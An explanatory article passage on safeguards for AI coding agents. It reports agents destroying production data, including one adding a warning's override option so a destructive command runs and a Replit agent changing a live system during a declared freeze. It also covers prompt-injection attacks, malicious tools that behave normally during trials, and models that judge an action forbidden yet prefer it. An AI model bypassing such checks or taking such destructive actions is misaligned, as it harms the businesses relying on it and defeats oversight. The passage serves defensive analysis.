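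They also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the program would have asked for approval. Some runs contained attacks, in which planted text tries to make the agent do harm. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the program would have stopped it in all of them. A simpler rule that asks before every change would have stopped 18. The program would have stopped the other 11 because it treats information sent through web requests as a possible leak.

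The protection would have required a lot of human attention. About 85% of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded would have paused for approval at least once. These figures come from replaying old runs from one model, so nobody knows how agents or their users would have responded to the pauses.

The experiments on recovery found that returning a shared system to its starting state can destroy data, a problem that doesn't arise when cleaning a flask. In all eight tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited it too, and the researchers restored the saved copy, which erased the colleague's work along with the agent's edit. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

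### One word in a command

Ding and colleagues define an agent's actions as strings of text, so nobody can list them all and remove the dangerous ones in advance, the way a chemist can with a list of reactions. Treating unfamiliar actions as R4 helps only if every action passes through the check, and an agent with an access token and a command line can bypass it.

Prisma, which makes database software, describes a warning that blocks destructive commands when no person is there to confirm them. The error message includes the option that turns the warning off, and agents often add it, which lets the command run. In one case, an agent asked to add a single field deleted 87 tables. The settings file pointed to the live database, and the tool didn't check for that.

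The same command can become destructive when the setup around it changes. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using an agent to work on a website. A small mistake in setting up a new laptop caused the software to misidentify what was live and what was safe to delete (Fortune, 2026). A command in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services, then wiped the live course platform, including its database. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) explains how it was later restored.

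An agent has to look up where the settings point before running such a command, because the command's wording doesn't show which data it would reach.

### Tools that behave well until it matters

Exploration also assumes that a tool will keep behaving as it did during the tests. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines malicious tools that give normal results while an agent tries them out and do harm only when the agent makes its final request. A Gaussian process would treat the normal results, which are part of the attack, as evidence that similar requests were safe.

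The benchmark has 1,970 episodes, in which harmful cases have harmless counterparts that look almost the same. The agent may make three trial requests before the final one. Yan and colleagues trained language models to judge the final request from the record of the trials. The judgements were of little use with only one or two trials, but with three, the best model accepted 4.2% of the malicious requests and rejected 5.0% of the normal ones.

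An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would still have about a 58% chance of getting at least one past that model. The results were also worse on unfamiliar kinds of cases, where a combined score (100 for a perfect defence, lower with either kind of error) dropped from 84.2 to 56.9. More trial requests improve the results but take longer, and they can't rule out a tool that waits for a situation the trials never create.

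### Judging an action unsafe and taking it anyway

A common safeguard is to ask the agent whether its next action is safe. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested whether the answer affects what the agent does. They gave three open-weight models the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed action, and in the other it chose what to do next. In every scenario, that action was possible but against the stated policy.

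The table covers 60 scenarios that the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Model | Judged the action forbidden but still preferred it |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 of 60 |

The researchers measured preferences from the probabilities the models gave to each possible action, so no model carried out an action. The models are also much weaker than the best current ones, and they differ greatly from one another. But 111 contradictions in 180 cases are too many to be occasional slips.

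To find the cause, Chen and colleagues altered the models' internal activity. Changes that reliably made a model judge an action as forbidden had little effect on which action it chose. At the standard strength, they had 1.0% to 3.6% of the effect of equally strong changes aimed directly at the choice, depending on the model. The figure stayed below 11% at every strength tested. The information that the action was forbidden was still present when the model chose, but it had little effect on the choice.

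Training such a model to recognise danger better may therefore not make it act more safely. Supplying the verdict in the prompt did strongly reduce the model's preference for the forbidden action. A separate program that refuses the request is even more dependable, because it works whatever the model prefers. The PocketOS agent wrote its list of broken rules after the deletion, so although the list seems to fit the same gap between recognising danger and acting safely, it doesn't show that the agent had judged the action unsafe beforehand.

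An instruction from the user can also fail. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit changed a live system during a declared freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. It wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Removing the agent's write access during the freeze would have enforced it.

### What permissions prevent and backups restore

Permission limits can't restore deleted data, but a token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. Crane complains that Railway offered no such restriction. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a project token created to manage the live site's web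 addresses would apparently still have been able to delete its database. A fourth option, OAuth, limits access to specific permissions the user has granted, but Railway designed it for other companies' apps.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and now also delays the deletion of backups. This is a good limit for agents because nobody has to predict which deletion will be a mistake, although somebody does have to notice the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but a company may not notice for months that an archive has been deleted.

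A backup also has to be out of reach of whatever could destroy the original. The ordinary backups at PocketOS failed together with the database, just as a planner and an interlock fail together when they share a faulty temperature probe. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased months of work on a finished season.

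Even a separate backup covers only certain events. Another Railway customer accidentally ran a command that deleted tables inside a database, and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. Railway replied in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the two situations were very different. Railway keeps a snapshot when somebody deletes a whole volume, but this customer had deleted only data inside one.

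PocketOS recovered its data, but that didn't undo the disruption to the rental companies on Saturday. Backups also can't retrieve information that has left the system. If an agent posts a password publicly, the company can change the password, but it can't take back anything someone copied before the change.
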